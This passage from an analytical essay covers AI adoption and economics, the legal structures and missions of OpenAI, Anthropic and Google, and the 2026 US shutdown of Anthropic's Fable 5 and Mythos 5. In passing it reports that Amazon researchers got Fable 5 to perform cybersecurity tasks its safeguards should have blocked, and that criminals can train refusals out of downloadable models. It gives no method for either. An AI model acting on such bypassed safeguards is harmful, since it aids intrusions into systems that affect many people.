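The gain to a whole economy depends on how many hours people spend using AI. Narayanan cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by between 0.125% and 0.875%. A repeat of the survey in August 2025 found that the share had reached 5.7%, with reported savings equal to 1.6% of all working hours. Those savings are workers' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

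Jobs have changed less than the headlines suggest. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026) cites a Harvard Business Review survey of over 1,000 executives. About 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made them because of AI they had already installed. New York now asks companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Employers may prefer not to admit that AI was a cause, though, and a company that stops hiring without layoffs doesn't fill in the form. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would expect without AI.

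### Who uses it

AI use is spread more evenly than spending on AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenAI's records with an automated analysis of about a million conversations. By July 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, around a tenth of the world's adults, and more than 70% of their messages were unrelated to paid work. Use was growing especially fast in countries with incomes of $10,000 to $40,000 per person, which include much of Latin America and parts of Asia but few of the poorest countries.

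Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 compared countries using a sample of a million Claude conversations. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what its working-age population would predict, India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2. Across countries, 1% more income per head went with about 0.7% more use, so a country with a tenth of the income would use Claude about a fifth as much. Claude is mostly a tool for programmers and office staff, so these figures probably exaggerate the gap between countries for AI in general. They also count conversations and don't measure how much each one helped.

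### Uses that bring in revenue

Coding was the first great commercial success of generative AI. A survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put Anthropic's share of the AI coding market at 54%, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) treats the company's dependence on coding as a risk. Coding attracted money because programmers are expensive, their employers already buy software, and a computer can test much of the result. A tuberculosis clinic has none of these advantages. Because coding was both technically easier and aimed at customers who could pay, it is hard to tell which of the two directed the industry's effort.

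Companies use AI in customer service to reduce their wage bills. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. Airbnb made a more modest claim in 2025, reporting that its assistant had reduced the number of customers who needed a human agent by 15%. Klarna's reversal supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the company had the technology and the incentive but still misjudged what its customers would accept.

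Advertising is a way to pay for serving users who do not subscribe. About 5% of ChatGPT's users had a subscription in late 2025, and in early 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic said it would not put ads in Claude.

Advertisers pay more to reach people who can spend more, so funding AI through advertising weakens the link between income and access without removing it. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per user in the United States and Canada, and about $4.50 per user in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. A company that funded a free chatbot this way would have much more reason to serve North American users well. It would also have a reason to keep people talking after they had got what they came for.

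Companion apps, whose users talk to an invented character, can be popular and still fail if their users don't pay. Character.AI reported about 20 million monthly users in 2025. According to Pennarun's *AI is getting cheaper. It's also risking becoming a walled garden*, the company's bankruptcy filings show that it spent roughly $10 million a month on computing, or about 50 cents per user. The company stopped developing its own models, switched to downloadable ones and doubled the output of some of its computers, but still failed in October 2026. Lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors had added to its troubles.

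Its assets included a record of what millions of people had confided to their characters. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. The company announced in December that a buyer had bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval, and that the sale would include user data, except for the accounts of under-18s. The grief of families and the exposure of private conversations are externalities. Better and cheaper models did not save the company or, as far as anyone can tell, protect its users.

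### Uses nobody directly paid for

Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis without being hired to, and any mathematician can now build on the proof for free. Google DeepMind put AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins online, where researchers in poor countries have free access to them. Both releases also bring publicity, which is valuable to Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares.

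Work of this kind goes ahead when somebody with access is interested in the problem and the remaining steps cost little, as they do for a proof but not for a tuberculosis drug. So the use of advanced AI depends least on the market in fields where finding the answer is nearly all of the work, and these are not necessarily the fields where people need help most.

Free access to chatbots reaches many more people than paid access. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) offered Americans money to give up generative AI for a month and found that they wanted about $98 on average. They used this to estimate a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024, while the main developers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. People may overstate how much they would miss something when offered money to give it up. Even if the true surplus were half the estimate, users would have received most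 of the value, much as Nordhaus found for earlier inventions.

Companies also use free plans to find future customers. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of its cheapest paid plan. A student in Bihar benefits from this, but the company can withdraw the free access when the year ends.

### Downloadable models from China

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives up this control, because anyone with suitable computers can then run, adapt and keep the model. Chinese companies, notably DeepSeek and Alibaba, have released many of the best such models. When DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, the company also offered to run it for customers at about $2 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1. Airbnb's chief executive said later that year that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's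 Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap.

Downloadable models limit what other sellers can charge. Suppose a law firm can check contracts with a downloadable model for 10 cents each, but the model misses a serious clause in three of every hundred contracts. A frontier model misses one in a hundred, and each miss costs the firm $50. The frontier model therefore saves the firm an average of $1 a contract, so its developer can charge at most $1.10, even if a lawyer would charge $40 for the same job. Once the downloadable model catches up, which now takes about four months, the developer can charge at most 10 cents for the old model.

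In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe a "commodity trap": if rival models are nearly the same, companies undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running the model, and nobody recovers the cost of building it. The companies that built railways and fibre-optic networks mostly made little or no profit, while their customers prospered. Anthropic's filing shows that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters, which may be a sign of this pressure.

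Narayanan and Kapur expect AI developers to protect themselves from falling model prices by selling software that customers find hard to leave. Anthropic already seems to be doing so. More than half of its large customers now use both its developer platform and one of its own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. If this works, users will keep less of the benefit than the falling prices suggest.

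Downloadable models do the most for people whom no frontier developer would bother to serve. A university in Nairobi could adapt one to Swahili and Kikuyu without permission, although it would still need to rent chips. Criminals have the same freedom and can train away a model's refusals, as do governments that want surveillance. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can withdraw it, whereas Washington could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

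### Why slow adoption now may not last

These figures support one part of the commercial argument, that over the next few years money will decide who gets the most capable systems in large quantities. Free plans and downloadable models will give a weaker version to almost anyone with a phone. The figures also support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a better model does not by itself reorganise a company. Both findings may stop holding in the 2030s because of how jobs are structured.

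Narayanan divides knowledge work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to do, doing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and answering for it. If AI did all of the middle part, people would finish a job in two-thirds of the time and produce 1.5 times as much. If it also took over delivery, they would produce three times as much. If it took over deciding as well, the work would need no human time. Most of the data from 2025 and 2026 describe AI taking over the middle part, and they would look the same whether AI was about to stall there or take over the other two parts within three years.

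Anthropic can serve as evidence for either side. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, yet headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to 5,300, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million over the same period, and a company whose revenue grows so much faster than its headcount may one day not need to hire.

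Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Both sides in the Asterisk essay expected much the same before strong AGI, so these figures cannot settle their dispute. New companies might be a better test. A firm founded in 2027 has no old departments to reorganise, so if such firms are still rare in 2032 despite much stronger models, the remaining obstacles are probably the human and legal ones Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If they are by then taking customers from every large insurer and law firm, adoption in 2026 will have been slow more because companies were old than because of any lasting limit on AI.

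## Whether companies' public missions have withstood commercial pressure

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise that their AI will benefit humanity. If they can keep that promise when it costs them money, they might serve people who cannot pay or keep a dangerous model off the market, and the argument that profit will decide how AI is used would be weaker than sales figures suggest. The three have very different legal structures. Google DeepMind is part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and has changed its legal form twice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate trust that chooses most of its directors.

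Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms. She tests whether the companies' different legal forms affect how they behave when money and mission conflict. If they do, OpenAI's behaviour should also have changed when its form did. Lévesque concludes that all three end up pursuing profit however they are organised, resolving any conflict "in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the cost of training and running AI, which keeps them dependent on investors.

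The word "any" makes this a bold claim, since one clear case of a company choosing its mission over money would refute it.

### OpenAI's changes of form

In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk to suggest that Google should not be the one to develop AI because it was a for-profit company, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. They and others founded OpenAI that year as a nonprofit, to which Musk gave $38 million. The Future of Life Institute notes that the founders thought being a nonprofit would leave them "unencumbered by profit incentives".

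In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, which capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft later invested more than $13 billion, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft claimed roughly 49% of the profits.

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. According to Gioino's (2026) Fortune article, *Harvard Law*, nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took Altman back, and the directors most concerned with safety left. The employees acted partly out of loyalty, but many also owned stakes in the company and were about to sell some of them at a high price.

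A year later OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain, the plan would have left an ordinary public benefit corporation and a separate charity with no stated connection to AI safety. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan for more than a year. OpenAI dropped its proposal to end the nonprofit's control and completed a different restructuring in October 2025.

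| | Who controls the business | Who has a claim on the profits |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019: nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | Nobody |
| 2019–2025: capped profit | The nonprofit's board | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the nonprofit |
| Since October 2025: public benefit corporation | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints every director | At closing: the Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, other investors and staff 47% |

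The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Whether that was a fair price for giving up the caps depends on how valuable AI becomes. To simplify, suppose the caps totaled $1 trillion and investors were paid first.

| Total profit OpenAI ever pays out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
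| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success and much less if it builds AI that takes over a large part of the world's work. The old caps on investors' profits protected the nonprofit's share in the second case, which is the outcome the capability argument predicts. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint at the time. He thought a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

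OpenAI answers that the Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion when it made the deal, so the warrant would start to pay at roughly $5 trillion if the company issued no new shares. The warrant would raise the last figure in the table by an amount OpenAI describes only as significant. A defender could add that uncapped shares made it easier to raise money, and that a quarter of a company that can afford its computers may be worth more than most of a company that cannot.

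The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little so far. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its 2025 grants at about $41 million, or 0.02% of its holdings at the end of that year. As a public charity, it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets annually, which would have been more than $8 billion. Selling that many shares in an unlisted company would also be difficult. At the time of the restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation promised $25 billion for health programmes, disease research and protection against risks from AI. If it keeps that promise, OpenAI's commercial success will have funded a lot of work that no customer would buy.

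### What the attorneys general obtained

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the conditions Jennings set. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no vote on the company's board.

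These are unusually strong terms for an American company, whose directors normally have to consider its shareholders. But neither Jennings's statement nor OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) mentions the committee ever having stopped a release.

The Foundation's directors hold these powers, but when the restructuring took effect, seven of the eight, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company they are supposed to check. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would join Kolter in serving only on the Foundation's board. To stop the company from releasing a profitable but risky model, most of the Foundation's directors would have to overrule a board they also sit on.

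The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a critic, Weissman, who calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. The board did try, however, when it fired Altman. The more serious weakness in the nonprofit's control is that the California agreement lets the Foundation's board give up the special shares that allow it to choose the company's directors. The board must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to this. He could go to court, but the agreement does not require his consent.

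### Musk's lawsuit

Musk accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking his donations for a charity and then turning it into a business for their own benefit. He asked for more than $100 billion in damages, payable to the nonprofit, and for the removal of both men. OpenAI replied that he was trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. On 18 May all nine jurors found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (Los Angeles Times, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*).

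Musk's claims failed because they were filed too late, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against OpenAI's conduct, although former directors testified at the trial that Altman had misled them.

The case suggests that public officials with legal authority over charities may be better placed than donors to enforce a company's mission. Two such officials obtained binding conditions without a trial, while a donor who was also a competitor spent years in litigation and got nothing.

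### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft put the capability argument into legal language by stating that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording from beginning to end.

The definition of AGI came from the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, which describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment, OpenAI said that selling products was the obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. The idea was that a partner could earn a good return on ordinary software, while AGI would stay under the nonprofit's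 control, for everyone's benefit.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". That is a poor test for a contract worth billions of dollars, because the parties could easily dispute whether it had been met. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore agreed on a measurable test in 2023. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total.

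The new definition changed the clause's effect as well as its precision. The clause was meant to limit investors, and under the charter's definition Microsoft might have lost its rights before it earned a good return. Under the new definition, Microsoft would lose them only when OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay those investors everything they were due, which came close to guaranteeing that investors would come first.

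In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test for AGI again, requiring an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. According to OpenAI (2025), confirmation would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. But Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 in any case, including models built after AGI, so the clause no longer kept AGI out of a commercial partner's hands.

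The remaining terms gave both OpenAI and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute whether AGI had arrived. If OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, that would come to about $7 billion on the roughly $35 billion OpenAI expects to take in during 2026. Declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI that money, and Microsoft would have had just as much reason to insist that AGI had not arrived.

The companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026, by coincidence the day Musk's trial began. Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but OpenAI may now license the same technology to others. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for the negotiations was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought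 might break their contract.

This history gives considerable support to the commercial argument. Every revision of the contract made Microsoft's income depend less on the technology's capabilities, and the last one came about because OpenAI wanted another sales channel. The contract now has no provision returning the technology to the nonprofit if AGI arrives, which leaves the Foundation's control of the board as the main protection.

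The history is much weaker evidence about AGI itself. Companies usually prefer dates to disputed terms, whatever they believe about the future, and the swap does not show when OpenAI expects AGI. OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft three years early if the panel confirmed AGI in 2027. That looks like a sign that it doubted this would happen, but it also gained the right to sell through Amazon, which might have been worth more. And if the capability argument is right, a licence that runs to 2032 may matter no more to the owner of a superintelligence than the clause would have.

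### OpenAI before its share sale

OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public. Wehner (2026) reported in June, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that the company had filed a confidential prospectus but had not decided when to list.

OpenAI's preparations for investors have already affected whom it intends to serve. On 3 December Brockman told staff that investors would soon examine the company's business figures more closely and that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. According to American reports collected in NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), managers asked staff to put projects that bring in money soon ahead of increasing the number of users. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so this priority moves the company towards those who can pay.

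OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, some 20% below its target. The company was on course to use $45 billion in cash during 2026, and had found only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking from private investors. This is the pressure Lévesque describes. The order came from the president of a company whose legal mission is to benefit all of humanity, but a temporary emphasis on revenue is compatible with that mission if the company would otherwise run out of money.

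### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and could design their company from scratch. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the five classes of shares the company had when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share and a claim on profits |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | A single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters |
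| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | A claim on profits but no ordinary votes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters only |

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide an ordinary shareholder vote against everyone else. The seven own about 10% of the company in roughly equal parts, so those four hold less than 6% of the shares. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that new share issues will not dilute the founders' vote.

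The trust, which should have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, is supposed to hold the company to its purpose. It has real power over the board, but others can override it. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whose research is the subject of Gioino's article, considered this a strength because he argued that guardians who know investors can remove them will push for the mission without going too far.

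Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that, as he reads the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the listing. He expects the trust to take over only once enough of the founders have left. Until then, it can prevail in a serious disagreement only if the founders or the employees side with it.

The arrangement at Anthropic lets the founders refuse a takeover, which protects the mission from one kind of commercial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predicted that companies with social aims would gradually lose them, a process they call "amoral drift", which the Harvard Law Review discusses in *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*. Takeovers are one way this happens. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if it keeps a costly promise to the public and $110 if it breaks the promise, and every shareholder wants the promise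 kept. A buyer who plans to break it offers $105. Each small shareholder knows that a few shares will not decide the outcome and sells for the extra $5, so the promise is broken even though none of the sellers wanted that.

AI companies with public missions still have to pay for computers. Anthropic has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on them, which would come to nearly $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were running at $68 billion a year. Most of the large contracts oblige it to pay whether or not it uses the machines.

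| | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.26 billion |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, which also reports a loss before tax of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of that was an accounting effect of the convertible notes Anthropic had used to raise money, which are loans that turn into shares. If a $100 note becomes convertible into shares worth $400, the accounts record a $300 loss, although no money has left the company. By June Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had nearly $132 billion.

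The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* puts the total raised in the listing at over $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies. Some of these companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing. They can influence it without votes. Microsoft, for example, had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 but could offer jobs to OpenAI's entire staff.

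*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which also weakens their own financial incentive. At the listing price the seven held nearly $150 billion, so they would keep about $30 billion. But they still have a reason to increase a fortune they plan to give away. A founder with a 50.1% vote is also independent of shareholders but not answerable to the public. If the trust's members failed to object to a decision, no voter or patient could remove them.

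In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published a safety policy that it said would require it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* compares this to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will now slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. Competition for customers and computing had made the original policy more expensive to keep. The founders had kept control throughout, so investors did not vote it away.

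### Google as the comparison

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has no foundation or trust to protect its mission. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still control it through shares with extra votes. Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* credits Alphabet and Meta with pioneering this arrangement. Google's founders therefore have about as much independence from shareholders as Anthropic's, but Google has no one whose job is to object on the public's behalf. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google reportedly ended those talks in 2021.

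Google's record is mixed in much the same way as the other two companies', though it should look clearly worse if legal form made a large difference. It gave away AlphaFold's protein structures. In 2018 it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone video. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute credits that decision to employees, who leaked details to the press and signed an open letter. Google then promised not to build AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025.

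Maven is an exception to Lévesque's rule, but a small one. The contract was worth very little to Google, which had over $100 billion in annual revenue, although it might have led to bigger ones. Losing engineers over it would also have been expensive.

Google's staff pushed the company towards its stated principles, while OpenAI's staff, in the fight over Altman, defeated directors who thought they were defending the company's principles. Both groups succeeded because their companies could not operate without them. A developer that could hand its research to AI would have much less to fear from an open letter by its staff.

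### Cases that count against Lévesque

OpenAI's restructuring is the best documented case. Its leaders wanted to end the nonprofit's control and had a strong financial reason to do so, but they failed. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't always prevail. The case doesn't show that OpenAI's mission restrained it, however, because the resistance came from two elected attorneys general applying charity law. They had that power in 2025 only because the founders had set OpenAI up as a charity in 2015. Google and Anthropic have never been nonprofits, so no attorney general could make the same demand of them.

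SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. According to *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (Nemitz, 2026), OpenAI opposed the bill and helped persuade the governor to veto it in 2024. Anthropic first asked for amendments that softened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two companies sell nearly the same product and the bill would have affected both, yet they took different positions. The difference is modest, since the amended bill would have required little that Anthropic was not already doing.

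Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models is a harder case for Lévesque, because the company put government business at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that legal design may explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently. On this account, Anthropic's operating company itself exists mainly to pursue the mission, while OpenAI's business increasingly earns money for its Foundation to spend on good works. The explanation is plausible, but the effect of legal design is hard to separate from the founders' personal convictions, or from the value of a principled reputation when recruiting researchers who worry about AI.

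Companies may have put their missions ahead of profit more often than outsiders can see. A company that decides not to build a lucrative product because it might do harm rarely announces the decision, whereas broken promises usually attract attention. This bias would make the companies look more mercenary than they are. The companies' own reasoning creates a bias in the other direction. Because Anthropic thinks it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer, it can describe almost any profitable decision as serving its mission.

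Some insiders find that reasoning unconvincing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned after three years of working on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that neither company was acting responsibly and that the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, some of Anthropic's current researchers publicly agreed with parts of his criticism.

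Lévesque's claim holds for most of the commercially important decisions, such as how to raise money, how fast to release models and who may license them, but not for all of them. The companies have sometimes given up money, mainly under pressure from people they could not ignore, such as an attorney general or their own engineers. The dispute with the Pentagon is the main exception, but one case is too few to show that Anthropic's legal structure was responsible.

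Fried doubts that structures like these can last. He and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, studied arrangements that let self-appointed guardians of a mission overrule investors. According to the abstract on LexBlog, they found only one earlier example, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and a year later Unilever overruled the board and gave the licensee permanent rights. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the attempt to fire Altman, which left him stronger and the people most worried about safety gone.

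Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the months after the board's decision, partly because investors disliked the company's failed bid for a drug maker's consumer business. Two cases are not much evidence, but in both, the guardians waited until a crisis and then used their power all at once, against people who could retaliate. They might have done better if they had refused smaller things earlier.

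Fried also would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement should investors in its share sale dislike the Foundation's powers and offer a low price. The sale could test that prediction. If OpenAI accepted the lower price instead, its owners would be giving up money for the sake of its mission.

Another promise may come due at about the same time. In its 2018 charter, which it has agreed to keep publishing, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. Its example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The AI Futures Project now thinks an AI that can replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and bases that forecast largely on Anthropic's progress. OpenAI has not offered to stop competing, and could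 reasonably answer that such a system is not AGI or that Anthropic is not ahead.

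## Whether governments or companies will hold back systems that would sell

OpenAI has never had to act on its promise to stop competing with a safer rival. But in 2026, companies and governments withheld several finished models from customers who would have paid for them. If capability is starting to outweigh profit in these decisions, such restrictions should become more common as models become more dangerous. However, a company may also restrict a model because it lacks the computers to run it or because a government requires it to.

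### Selling to a chosen few

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and offered it only to selected partners. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes them as a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government. The model had reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. Anthropic said it limited access because criminals could use the same skill to break into systems.

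Limited computing capacity may be another reason Anthropic restricted Mythos. According to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*, OpenAI sent its investors a memo saying that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 and estimating that Anthropic had 1.4. The memo cited an analyst who thought the shortage might have influenced Anthropic's decision. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but the idea is plausible. A company that can run an expensive model only on a small scale loses few sales by limiting who can use it, and citing safety makes it look better than admitting it lacks chips.

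Anthropic's next release helps to separate the two explanations. In June it sold Fable 5 to the public but restricted Mythos 5 to approved users. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so the two presumably need about the same computing power to answer a question. Since Anthropic could evidently run Fable 5 for the public, a chip shortage is a poor explanation for restricting Mythos 5. A shortage may still explain the April decision, because Anthropic leased a large data centre from SpaceX between then and June.

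A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it. Willison quotes a complaint by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while restricting everyone else. Howard proposes instead that everyone except the leading company be allowed to do AI research with the leading model, and he thinks the frontier would then stand still by definition. It would probably still move, because a rival could use the model to build a better one and would only then come under the ban. His complaint is stronger than his remedy, since a developer that limits sales of a model but keeps using it for research may be giving up revenue now for a longer lead later.

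### The order of 12 June

The White House had already blocked Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos in the spring, according to thezvi's *AI #167*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department took a much stronger measure.

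The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* gives the fullest account. The department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reportedly gave it as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

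The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon, which owns shares in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could do the same things, and more than a hundred security experts agreed in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified the order.

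On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that, in return for the department lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

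Fable 5 was easier to stop than the encryption software Washington failed to restrict in the 1990s. The model ran only on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners operated, so a single letter could get it switched off worldwide in an evening.

NDTV Profit says the shutdown was costly, but Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still about 2.4 times the previous quarter's. Nineteen days without its two newest models did little visible damage, although some customers may have left later, and a year-long ban would do more harm.

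OpenAI faced a similar but milder restriction. In late June, at the government's request, it initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners that officials had vetted. OpenAI said such limits "should not become the long-term default". The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Altman accepted the need for extensive safety testing but did not like the government choosing the customers.

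### Whether this amounts to licensing

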